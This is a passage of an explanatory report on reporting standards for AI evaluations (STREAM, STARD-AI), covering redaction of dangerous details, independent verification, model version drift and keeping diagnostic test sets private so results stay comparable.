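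This objection applies more fairly to the length of the full guidelines. Vinay and colleagues consider STARD-AI's length a possible barrier to its use. To limit the burden, STREAM asks mostly for information that a careful evaluator already has, and its developers found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

Some details are harder to report because they could help someone build a weapon, attack a company's systems or prepare a model for the test. Under STREAM, developers may withhold dangerous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement about what it saw. For private tests, they should include one sample question, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. The state laws also allow redactions, but developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely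 can, and keep the full text for five years.

An outside statement is only as reliable as the body that makes it, so readers should know who paid that body, how much time it had, and whether it saw the raw results or only a summary. Most of the ten entries contain nothing dangerous. Safety is rarely a good reason to withhold the number of false alarms, the model version or the human experts' qualifications, though a company may have commercial reasons to do so.

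Developers can also object that the standards move too slowly. STARD-AI was due in the third quarter of 2021, according to its plan, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*. It appeared four years later, by which time general-purpose language models had become common subjects for such studies. A company may also change a model it hosts without telling the researchers who tested it. Kachmar and colleagues therefore ask for the exact model name, access date, prompts, settings, and repeat runs.

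A result with this information still goes out of date, but readers can see when. Researchers can also design a study to be easy to update. In the wrist study, the X-rays, follow-up results and doctors' answers would all remain valid for similar patients, so testing version 2.2 might take an afternoon. The researchers would need to keep the X-rays private and publish the score of every version they ran. If the developer used those scores to decide which version to release, comparing the chosen version with the doctors again would require a new set of patients.
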